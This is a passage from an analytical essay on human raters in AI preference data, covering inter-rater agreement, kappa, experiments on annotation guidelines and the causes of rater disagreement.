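Asking raters to explain their choices can help to settle such questions. The raters who judged research reports wrote a justification for each choice, which the researchers used for quality control but not for training. A written justification lets a developer correct a rater who has misread a rule, but the rater still makes the choice and may have thought of the reason afterwards.

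Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, had raters cite guidelines instead of labels. The task was to classify sentences from news articles as subjective or objective, using 12 guidelines. One pair of raters labelled 200 sentences in the usual way. Another pair picked the guidelines that applied to each sentence, without knowing which label each guideline led to, and the researchers then derived the labels from those choices. Hiding the labels stopped raters from choosing a label first and looking for a guideline to justify it.

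The raters who labelled directly reported relying more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulting the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. They may have absorbed the guidelines by then, but no one could tell from their labels whether they had.

Citing guidelines revealed disagreement that the labels alone would have hidden. The two raters who cited guidelines chose different ones for 115 sentences but gave 66 of those sentences the same label. For 58 of the 66, they had no guideline in common. A developer that saw only the labels would have counted all 66 as agreement, although the raters might label a later sentence differently if only one of their guidelines covered it.

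The method made raters more accountable but not more uniform. Their agreement on labels was slightly lower than the other pair's, at 0.46 against 0.54 in the first batch and 0.58 against 0.62 in the second. The method also took longer, about 150 minutes per 100 sentences instead of 60. With four raters and a single task, the study can't show how well the method would work for comparing chatbot responses, where several guidelines may apply to each response and conflict.

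If raters cited the guidelines they used, the developer would know that two guidelines conflict in the feverish baby's case, but it would also need to ask which one the rater had put first. If raters could also answer "no guideline applies", the developer could use those answers to count the gaps in its guidelines.

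## What agreement rates between raters show

When raters give only labels, without reasons or citations, the main evidence of whether they apply the same standard is how often they agree.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If they compare 100 pairs of responses and choose the same response in 73, they agree 73% of the time. But two raters who tossed a coin for each pair would already agree about half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

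kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if they answered at random but gave each answer as often as they do now. With two equally common answers, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.23/0.5, or 0.46. If raters are instead deciding whether a response contains medical advice, and 80% of their answers are "no", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 73% gives a kappa of 0.05/0.32, or about 0.16.

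Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. According to Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha covers groups in which raters don't all rate every item. They advise against reporting plain percentages. For a forced choice between two responses in random order, using kappa instead of a percentage makes little difference, because both answers are about equally common and kappa is then about twice the agreement rate minus 1.

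Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference when a fault is rare. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked raters whether messages written by AI agents leaked private information or omitted something relevant. Raters agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for omissions. Raters marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance.

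Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to this imbalance. But judging by the figures, when one rater marked an omission, a second rater marked the same response only about 27% of the time. The raters hadn't seen the search results and stored memories available to the agent, so they mostly had to judge what one message lacked by comparing it with the other.

Perfect agreement can leave kappa undefined. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how models use remembered preferences, two raters marked all 400 preferences as still valid. Chance agreement was also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. The same raters chose the same set of acceptable replies in only 62% of the situations.

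### The early figures

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's summaries, InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant:

| Source | Who judged the same comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A rater and a researcher | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters who produced training data | 72.6% |
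| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters hired without screening | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | A rater and a researcher | 63% |

The 63% that Bai and colleagues report measures agreement between raters and researchers. They call it poor compared with the OpenAI papers, but the right comparison is with the 77% for summaries, not with the InstructGPT figures. As *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out, the public dataset has only one rater per prompt, so nobody can use it to work out how often Anthropic's raters agreed with one another. The 63% is also based on only about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspect were unrepresentative because their reward models predicted raters' choices several percentage points less accurately on them than on the full test set.

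On the same 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it was trained on raters' judgments. It may have learned what the raters had in common and lost some of their individual mistakes. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between individuals and groups. Its scores for responses, based on criteria that members of the public had written or rated, predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time but matched the order of responses in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time.

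OpenAI screened some of InstructGPT's raters, partly for agreement with its researchers, but the unscreened raters agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did. Screening can't explain their higher agreement, but they may have had easier comparisons or more similar tastes.

Agreement rates depend heavily on which pairs raters are asked to compare. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The hardest pairs contained two summaries from the same trained model, and the easiest contained one summary from a model and one written by a person. A developer could therefore raise its agreement rate by showing raters easier pairs, without changing the guidelines or the raters.

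Correcting for chance also changes the comparison between OpenAI's early projects. Ziegler and colleagues reported that researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time, compared with 73% in the later project. But the earlier project offered four texts to choose from, so chance agreement was only about 25% and the kappa is about 0.47, against 0.46 for the later project. Raters in the earlier project agreed with researchers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other, for kappas of 0.17 and 0.28. In the later project they agreed 77% of the time, for a kappa of 0.54. The tasks weren't identical, but OpenAI's closer supervision seems to have brought raters nearer to the researchers without making the researchers more consistent with each other.

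### Preference data from 2025 and 2026

More recent agreement rates tend to be somewhat higher. PrivacyAlign's raters agreed 78.1% of the time on which message they preferred. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time on 300 samples from *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically.

Leaving out difficult answers can account for part of an apparent improvement in agreement. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of generated images. When two of them both picked an image rather than calling a tie, they picked the same one 83.8% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.68. The kappa was 0.49 when ties were counted as a third answer.

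The highest figure, a kappa of 0.890, comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset by the chip company Nvidia. Three to five raters scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). This version of kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, Wang and colleagues kept only the three scores closest to one another for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart. If five raters gave −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the last two scores would be removed and the remaining three would nearly agree. Wang and colleagues list this filtering among the reasons for the high figure. The figure measures how consistent the finished dataset is, which is useful to anyone training on it, but it is a poor measure of how much the raters disagreed.

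Without such filtering, agreement can be much lower. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each model response. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

### How one rate fits opposite explanations

Suppose that the guidelines settle every comparison, and that each rater independently finds the developer's answer with probability q. Two raters agree when both find it or both miss it:

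agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.84, agreement is about 73%. On this explanation, the guidelines have no gaps, and raters slip on 16% of items.

Suppose instead that raters make no mistakes, but the guidelines determine the answer in only 46% of comparisons. Raters are unanimous on those and split evenly on the other 54%, where any two of them agree half the time. Agreement is again 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73%. The first explanation fits the view of raters as instruments, but under the second, raters decide more than half of the answers themselves.

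With five raters per item, the two explanations predict different patterns:

| Split among five raters | Slips on 16% of items | Even division on 54% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 42% | 49% |
| 4 to 1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3 to 2 | 18% | 34% |

Lone dissenters are common when raters make random mistakes, and narrow majorities are common when many questions really divide them. Most of OpenAI's data can't be checked for these patterns because it has only one label per comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a public dataset with at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough to see them.

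Agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77% when OpenAI combined three raters' answers in its summarization project. If the disagreement came from raters and researchers making independent mistakes at the same rate, agreement should have risen to about 78%. If it came from pairs of summaries on which they were evenly divided, agreement should have stayed at 72%, because a majority of three raters would be no more likely than one rater to match a researcher's choice on those pairs. So most of the disagreement about summaries probably didn't come from evenly divided opinion.

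That still doesn't show that the guidelines worked. The arithmetic would be the same if there were no right answer and 84% of people liked one summary better, because raters and researchers would then share a preference that might have nothing to do with the guidelines.

It is quite plausible that raters misreport their preferences about 16% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. If each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time, two people with identical preferences would also agree 68% of the time. An agreement rate in the low seventies therefore doesn't require any difference in values. But some of these people may not have had a settled preference. They favoured the same response again 58.6% of the time when they had first called it only slightly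 better, compared with 73.9% when they had called it much better.

Researchers can also try to remove the gaps before they measure agreement. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, wrote detailed guidelines for seven labelling tasks. Ten professional raters tested each set of guidelines on about 50 items, and the researchers answered their questions and revised the rules. Five raters then labelled each of 1,500 items per task. Kappa ranged from 0.39 for a yes-or-no judgment about medical privacy to 0.84 for sorting billing cases into 31 categories.

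Ke and colleagues say their procedure ensures that the remaining disagreement reflects difficult items rather than different readings of the rules. The kappas can't confirm this, because raters who confidently read "private" in different ways would have had no reason to ask about it. Neither a low agreement rate nor an effort to clarify the guidelines is therefore enough to show whether the guidelines settle the answer.

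### Whose judgment raters could copy

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats disagreement between researchers and raters as a problem of label quality. That makes sense only if the researchers are reasonably consistent with each other. Researchers agree with each other 73% of the time, so a rater who copied one of them perfectly would still disagree with another 27% of the time.

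In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points, and raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, with a margin of 2. How often a rater could match a researcher depends on why the researchers disagree. If they share a view but each misjudges 16% of pairs, a rater who always found the shared view would match any one researcher 84% of the time. If they are evenly divided on 54% of pairs, no rater could be expected to do better than 73%. Given the margins of error, the raters' 77% fits either explanation. It also doesn't show that raters understood the researchers' views better than the researchers did.

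*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests having several researchers judge summaries that raters have already labelled. This would show whether a rater disagreed with the researchers in general or only with the one who checked the label.

A developer whose staff disagree can still have a single position, as a court does when it splits five to four, but it has to make a decision first. OpenAI's researchers never judged most of the comparisons their raters labelled, so those raters had no decision to copy.

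### High agreement without much help from guidelines

Raters may agree because they grew up in similar places, did the same kind of work or share common sense. Members of the public who had not seen OpenAI's rules agreed about 80% of the time with a model applying them. InstructGPT's trained raters agreed with one another less often, though the tasks were different.

Training can also produce agreement that the written guidelines don't explain. OpenAI's instructions for comparing summaries listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, with the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Raters were supposed to learn how to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback. Wang and colleagues noticed that raters from Scale AI tended to give strong preferences, while those from Translated, another vendor, more often called a response only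 slightly better. They suggest that Scale might have trained its raters to be decisive, perhaps without intending to, though the two groups also judged different prompts.

Language models used as raters are an extreme case of shared background. In *TaP*, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, much more often than people did. Models trained on similar text may share tendencies and overlook the same things, so their higher agreement doesn't show that the instructions were clearer to them.

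Even when guidelines produce agreement, raters may agree on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers in Los Angeles sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a crime-fighting lawman, which few viewers would have done. A developer whose raters agree 90% of the time may have the same problem if its rules define "harmful" in a way that is easy to apply but misses what the developer cares about.

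A developer can attribute a high agreement rate to its guidelines only if it knows how often similar raters agree on the same items without the guidelines. If they agree 78% of the time without guidelines and 80% with them, most of the agreement comes from the raters' shared background. Raters from a different background, given the same guidelines, might agree with each other just as often but on different answers.

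## Testing whether detailed guidelines make raters judge alike

Researchers can test the effect of guidelines directly by randomly dividing one pool of raters into groups, giving each group different guidelines, and having everyone judge the same items. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in background and taste. If the raters in one group then agree with each other much more than those in the other groups do, their guidelines are the most likely reason. Comparing two finished projects can't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the raters and items also differ.

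### Sixty raters and 200 posts

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ran this test on hate speech. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of ten men and ten women. Everyone judged the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
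|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | The post must be abusive and target a protected group, or its members for belonging to it | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Full criteria, behind a link | 93.7% | 0.78 |

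The two lower agreement rates are worse than they look. Judging by the kappas, about four in five answers in each group were the same, so raters answering at random in that proportion would have agreed about 67% of the time.

Röttger and colleagues also used only hard posts, those on which three earlier raters, working from a brief definition, had split two to one. If each group split evenly whenever its raters disagreed, the personal-view group split on about 50% of the posts and the group with detailed guidelines on only 12%. This is strong evidence for the instrument view in projects with detailed guidelines.

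The short-definition group is evidence against seeing raters as the developer's instruments when guidelines are thin. These raters were given the researchers' definition, yet they agreed no more than people asked for their personal opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Deciding whether a post is "abusive" takes nearly as much judgment as deciding whether it is hateful. A developer that defines "harmful" in one sentence will probably get its raters' own opinions.

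The comparison has one flaw, which is that the detailed-guidelines prompt also said the researchers wanted objective judgments and asked raters to disregard their own feelings. The short-definition prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, did not. Some of the rise from 0.15 to 0.78 could therefore come from this request, though it is hard to see how asking people to be objective would by itself lead them to the same answers. A fourth group given the request and the short definition would have shown whether it did.

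### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

The experiment illustrates the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation, which Kirk and colleagues later applied to language model data. Descriptive labels record raters' own views, like a very fine-grained opinion survey, while prescriptive labels record how raters apply the one view in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. Röttger and colleagues think neither is better in general, since someone studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels and a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

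In a prescriptive project, disagreement between raters means that either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In a descriptive project, the same disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to find, but these projects need many raters from the right population. The cost of collecting labels from 641 people limited one study of toxic language to 15 examples.

In Coyne's terms, prescriptive annotation gives raters the extension role, and descriptive annotation mostly treats them as evidence of opinion. Röttger and colleagues add that prescriptive annotation helps accountability because outsiders can read the guidelines and object to the view in them, which they can't do in the same way when the standard exists only in the raters' heads.

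Many projects are neither fully descriptive nor fully prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and classed four as descriptive to some degree, five as prescriptive to some degree and two as not clearly either. One of those two gave raters 11 criteria, but these included items such as whether a post "uses a problematic hashtag". A list of criteria doesn't constrain raters much if each item depends on their opinion. Röttger and colleagues warn that data collected this way neither captures a range of beliefs nor applies one belief consistently.

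They also accept that even good prescriptive guidelines have gaps, which raters will fill with personal judgment. In their best group, about 6% of comparisons between raters still showed disagreement.

### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the author

The experiment measured only whether raters agreed with one another. Like the coders in Los Angeles who sorted television programmes by violence, they could have agreed closely and still misunderstood what the people who wrote the guidelines meant.

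*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found something close to this with language models as judges. The researchers preregistered their comparisons and clarified scoring rubrics without looking at any human scores. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, judges agreed more with one another under the clarified rubric than under either the original or a control version with random clauses. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (estimate −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, the judges' agreement with one another didn't rise enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set. People may respond differently to a clearer rubric, but a developer that revises its guidelines by watching only the agreement rate risks the same result.

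Fidelity is easier to test when researchers can calculate what the standard requires. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared short sequences of moves in a grid-world, a simple game played on squares. Researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of ten. One group was taught to judge the moves by adding up the rewards collected, another by how far the moves fell short of the best available, and the third was taught neither method. Since each method implies definite preferences, the researchers could compare people's choices with the method they had learned, as well as with other people's choices. A developer can't copy this exactly, because no formula gives the right answer to a question about a feverish baby, so its own staff would have to label the items first.

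The hate speech experiment also had only 20 raters per group, all in one country. They answered a single yes-or-no question about posts of at most 140 characters, so they never had to weigh several qualities against one another.

### Tests closer to model training

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-group experiment with people choosing between chatbot responses. The closest is a small study in RubricBench, where Zhang and colleagues had people choose between pairs of responses under two sets of criteria. People picked the response that the dataset marks as better 92.0% of the time with criteria written by people, and 61.0% of the time with criteria written by a model. The second figure is not much better than guessing, or than the 58.0% that Gemini 3 Flash got with its own rubrics.

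The 31-point gap between the two figures suggests that these raters followed the criteria they were given, even when the criteria led them to the worse response. If they had gone by their own preferences, the figures would have been about the same. The gap supports the instrument view more directly than high agreement does, because it shows that changing the criteria changes the raters' choices. However, RubricBench's deliberately misleading pairs probably exaggerate the effect.

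Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *BABELSAFE*. They built a safety test in 13 language settings from rules that a model had extracted from AI regulations. To check the labels, they showed raters recruited through Prolific an item, its risk category and the relevant rule. The raters only had to say whether the item broke that rule. Their individual judgments matched the dataset's label 88.1% of the time for simple user requests, but only 72.6% of the time for responses written by models, which are closest to what raters judge in training.

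The gap between this 72.6% and the 93.7% from the hate speech experiment doesn't show that guidelines don't work for chatbots. The 72.6% measures how often raters matched the dataset's labels, which came from five language models, at least four of which had to give the same label. Nobody established that the models had applied the rule correctly. Zhao and colleagues also designed the responses to be borderline. The safe ones appear to engage with a harmful request and then steer away from it without refusing, and the unsafe ones avoid openly malicious wording. The study also had no group without the rule, so the rule may have helped a great deal.

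Ten people judged each of 260 responses, and the majority matched the label for 82.7% of them. On the other 45, the majority went against the label or the raters split five to five. If every rater had made careless mistakes 27.4% of the time, independently and at the same rate on all responses, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all 45. Either many raters read the rule differently from the models, or some responses were much harder than others.

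Researchers have varied guidelines more systematically when a model does the rating. In *AIR* (2025), a language model rated responses with no guidelines, with basic scoring instructions or with detailed questions written for each prompt. Training on the data rated without guidelines produced the best model overall. Longer instructions therefore don't necessarily give better training data, although a model can perform well without following anyone's rules.

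### Asking for facts or for a verdict

The wording of the question can matter even when the rule stays the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. Some raters saw the code and said whether an item broke it. Others didn't see the code and said only whether each feature was present, such as whether a dog was large. The researchers then applied the code to these answers, counting any item with at least one prohibited feature as a violation. Each code had its own set of 2,000 items, and 20 people judged every item in each condition.

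Raters who saw the code found fewer violations than the fact-finding group. The gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the meal items. Telling the fact-finding group what their judgments were for, such as deciding whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space, didn't remove the difference.

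Part of the gap might be arithmetic. Someone who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake, and with a 3% error rate on each, about 9% of harmless items would count as violations. But raters who saw the code were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. (They named these features after giving their verdict, to justify it, so the verdict may have influenced the answers.)

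Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that people don't judge violations by finding facts and then mechanically applying a rule. Their raters had a clear rule and still applied it leniently. A rater who knows that a dog labeled "large" will have to leave may want to be surer before using the label, or may consider the code's purpose, as Fuller would recommend.

The developer can avoid this softening by asking raters only for facts and then applying the rule on its own. Whether the developer should do this depends on how literally it meant the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues take people's verdicts as the target, and by that standard the models they trained on factual labels found too many violations. A developer that meant its rule literally could say that the factual labels were faithful to the rule and that the raters who gave verdicts were too lenient.

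(Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual labels "descriptive", but they don't mean personal opinions, as Röttger and colleagues do.)

### What raters pick up from the examples

Guidelines usually include worked examples, and raters can learn more from these than the developer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of test questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a recurring word pattern, and about 60% of the questions workers then wrote had the same pattern. For one dataset about how long events last, every example contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected test questions, though workers could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration".

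Parmar and colleagues tested whether the patterns were just natural ways to ask by collecting questions for two datasets without showing workers any examples. The patterns became much less common. Giving more examples didn't reliably help. In five datasets with relatively many examples, workers used the pattern even more often than the instructions did.

These people were writing items rather than rating them, but some preference projects ask raters to do both. Anthropic's early raters wrote the messages that the model answered, so examples in their instructions could have affected which topics the model trained on as well as which answers they preferred. This influence comes from the developer, but it is hard to call it the developer's judgment, since nobody decided that most questions should begin with "how long".

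*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric brought model raters closer to human ones, though the effect depended on the subject and the model. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples, for instance by showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool.

### How developers revise guidelines

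To develop detailed guidelines, someone usually writes a draft, several raters separately label a small pilot set, and the project's staff look at the items on which the raters differ. The staff explain any clear rule that a rater has misread, and if a rule is unclear, they amend it and run another pilot.

*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, describes a fairly complete procedure. Its researchers drafted guidelines with scales and example answers, and financial experts revised them. Two raters then labelled a pilot set without seeing each other's answers. The researchers used the disagreements to refine the guidelines and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable. Experts settled the remaining disagreements in the full dataset.

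When a pilot is repeated until the raters agree, they go through several rounds of discussion, and they may agree because of what they remember from those discussions rather than because of what the guidelines say. To guard against this, ShiJianBench gave the final guidelines to two people who had not helped develop them. On 30 conversations, the newcomers' agreement was 0.90 for the logic of the dialogue and 0.78 for its realism. The sample is small, but any developer could easily run this check, and it tests the written guidelines much better than another round with the original raters would.

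Revising guidelines doesn't always get raters to agree. After Ke and colleagues revised theirs in this way, raters still agreed far less on the yes-or-no question about medical privacy than on a task with 22 categories of medical terms, where kappa was 0.82. How well a revised guideline works seems to depend a good deal on its subject.

### How much training lies outside the text

New raters on an established project usually get training even though the guidelines are finished. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, argue that this need for training is a sign that the text is incomplete. Raters learn from the corrections they receive, so the guidelines can go unrevised. A language model given only the guidelines doesn't have those corrections, so testing one is a convenient way to find what the text leaves out.

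They gave GPT-4o the guidelines for a collection of medical abstracts in which experts had marked every mention of a disease. They scored its work from 0 to 1 with a measure that falls when the model misses a mention or marks something wrongly:

| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---|
| A short task description | 0.36 |
| The original guidelines | 0.46 |
| Guidelines that a model had revised after seeing its errors | 0.50 |
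| Guidelines that a human expert had revised | 0.58 |

Some of the errors came from conventions that nobody could work out from the ordinary meaning of "disease". The model tended to skip "tumor", treating it as a symptom, but the experts had marked it as a disease because the project's medical vocabulary lists tumors and cancers under one heading. They had also marked "DM" as myotonic dystrophy. A newcomer would expect "MD", but that abbreviation already stood for muscular dystrophy in the vocabulary.

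The text explains only part of the shortfall, because a more capable model gets more out of it. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) gave GPT-5 guidelines for the same collection. Its score rose from 0.46 without them to 0.73 with them, and revising them added only 0.03 more. The earlier study had treated 0.80 as good enough, based on the lowest agreement among the collection's human experts. GPT-5 came close to that from the written rules alone, so in this project the training outside the text may have mattered less than GPT-4o's results suggest. But finding disease names is a narrower job than judging helpfulness, and training raters to judge helpfulness may involve much more that nobody writes down.

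The revisions also had side effects. GPT-5 had been missing conditions that appear in lists of symptoms, such as "anemia" and "rash", so the revised guidelines required it to mark each one. On the ten documents used for revision, misses of this kind fell from seven to one. But the new rule also led the model to mark a phrase that the experts had left unmarked, in a sentence about a disease that causes copper to build up in the body. Hart would have expected something like this, since the new rule was also general and had doubtful cases of its own.

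### Who decides when hard cases change the rule

In all these projects, raters or models expose the problem and someone else chooses the solution, so revising the guidelines formally leaves the developer in charge. Ke and colleagues answered their raters' questions themselves, and for ShiJianBench, financial experts decided disputes. In the medical projects, the existing expert labels were the standard, so a revision counted as an improvement only if it brought the model closer to them. Röttger and colleagues likewise make the dataset's creators responsible for clarifying the guidelines.

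The content of the new rule can still come from the raters. Suppose that in a pilot with ten raters, seven think a chatbot may choose times for pill reminders and three call it medical advice. The developer, which has never considered reminders, may well adopt the majority's reading because it seems sensible and will be the easiest to teach. Hundreds of later raters will then apply it as the developer's policy, with high agreement, and an audit of their labels would find very little discretion. The policy might have been the opposite if ten different people had been in the pilot.

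A supporter of the instrument view can reply that the developer knew what it was adopting and could have refused. An ordinary label differs in this respect, because it may rest on a choice that the developer never notices. Many organisations also make rules this way, with staff proposing and managers approving. But under this arrangement, the few people in a pilot can have far more influence than the many who label the data afterwards, and the agreement rate does not reflect that influence. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing which belief to write into the guidelines can shut out minority views, and they advise using raters with varied backgrounds and experiences even in prescriptive projects. In a project that revises its guidelines, that advice matters most for the pilot.

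## Finding out why raters disagree

When raters in a pilot disagree about pill reminders, the developer's staff have to find out why before they can respond sensibly. A rater may have misapplied the guidelines, or the guidelines may be unclear. Raters may also read a rule the same way but want different things from the model, or they may have no real preference about the item.

Why raters disagree matters to the debate over whether they are instruments of the developer or constituents. Disagreement caused by a mistake is compatible with the instrument view, because a clerk who mistypes an address is still working for the company. If raters disagree because they read an unclear rule differently, they are using discretion that the developer never assigned to them. If they read the rule the same way but value different things, their own judgment is shaping the labels, as the constituent view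 holds. Labels from a rater with no settled preference undermine both views, because they reflect neither the developer's judgment nor the rater's.

Each cause calls for a different test and a different response:

| Cause | How to test for it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Include items with an obvious answer; ask the rater to look again | Retrain raters or check their work |
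| Unclear rule | Ask raters what the rule means, clarify it and have them judge again | Rewrite the rule |
| Differing values | Find raters who read the rule alike and see whether they take the same side on related items | Decide whose values should count |
| No settled preference | Show the same item again later, in a different order or wording | Discard the label or offer a "no preference" answer |

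### Showing the same item twice

Raters who slip or have no real preference often give a different answer when they see an item again. When raters disagree because the rules are unclear or their values differ, each usually repeats their earlier answer. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean "informative" while a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", and both will probably still do so next month. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repeating items can't detect this kind of disagreement, because each rater is consistent.

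A single repeated item reveals little about a rater, since someone who chooses between two responses at random will make the same choice again half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and 20 other items between each item and its repeat. By their estimate, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

Researchers rarely check whether a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. When Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, asked ten researchers about this in their own projects, one replied, "Like, check over your own work?" They also cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported how consistent raters were with themselves.

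If a rater's answer does change, the developer still has to work out whether the rater made a mistake or had no real preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used two checks that help with this. Raters scored the similarity of pairs of responses from 1 to 5. They saw some pairs again much later in reverse order, and other pairs contained two identical responses. The raters gave the identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 judgments, so they were paying attention. They repeated their exact score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and scores changed by only a third of a point on average. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than which response is better.

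If each rater's answers stay the same but the raters differ from one another, the developer can ask them how they read the rule. Ke and colleagues looked at the pattern of labels instead. Their five raters gave five different labels on only about 1% of items. They take this as evidence that their guidelines were clear, because unclear guidelines should scatter the answers. But an unclear rule often has just two plausible readings, which could split the raters three to two. The test also can't detect an unclear rule on a yes-or-no question, where five raters can give at most two different answers.

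Harvey and colleagues add that an item may lack information raters need, as when they have to judge a summary without seeing the article. They also describe research in which managers treated nearly all disagreement as error, rejected the work and refused to pay for it, which does nothing to fix an unclear rule.

### Ten sources of disagreement in two datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters from a pool of 189. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five raters from a pool of roughly 1,000, who scored the two responses separately. They counted a pair as divergent if raters favoured different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and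 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

After reading 100 divergent pairs from each dataset, the researchers drew up a list of ten causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| What raters differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How to interpret an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
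| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Much of the disagreement was about style. When a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Other disagreements came from ambiguous requests. When a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described itself as a server and the other imitated a server's screen. Refusals were a much more common cause of disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so the mix of causes depends heavily on what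 users ask.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than raters' errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of cases. But Zhang and colleagues did not count the raters' own mistakes. The last row of the table refers to errors in the model's responses, which some raters missed and others thought unimportant.

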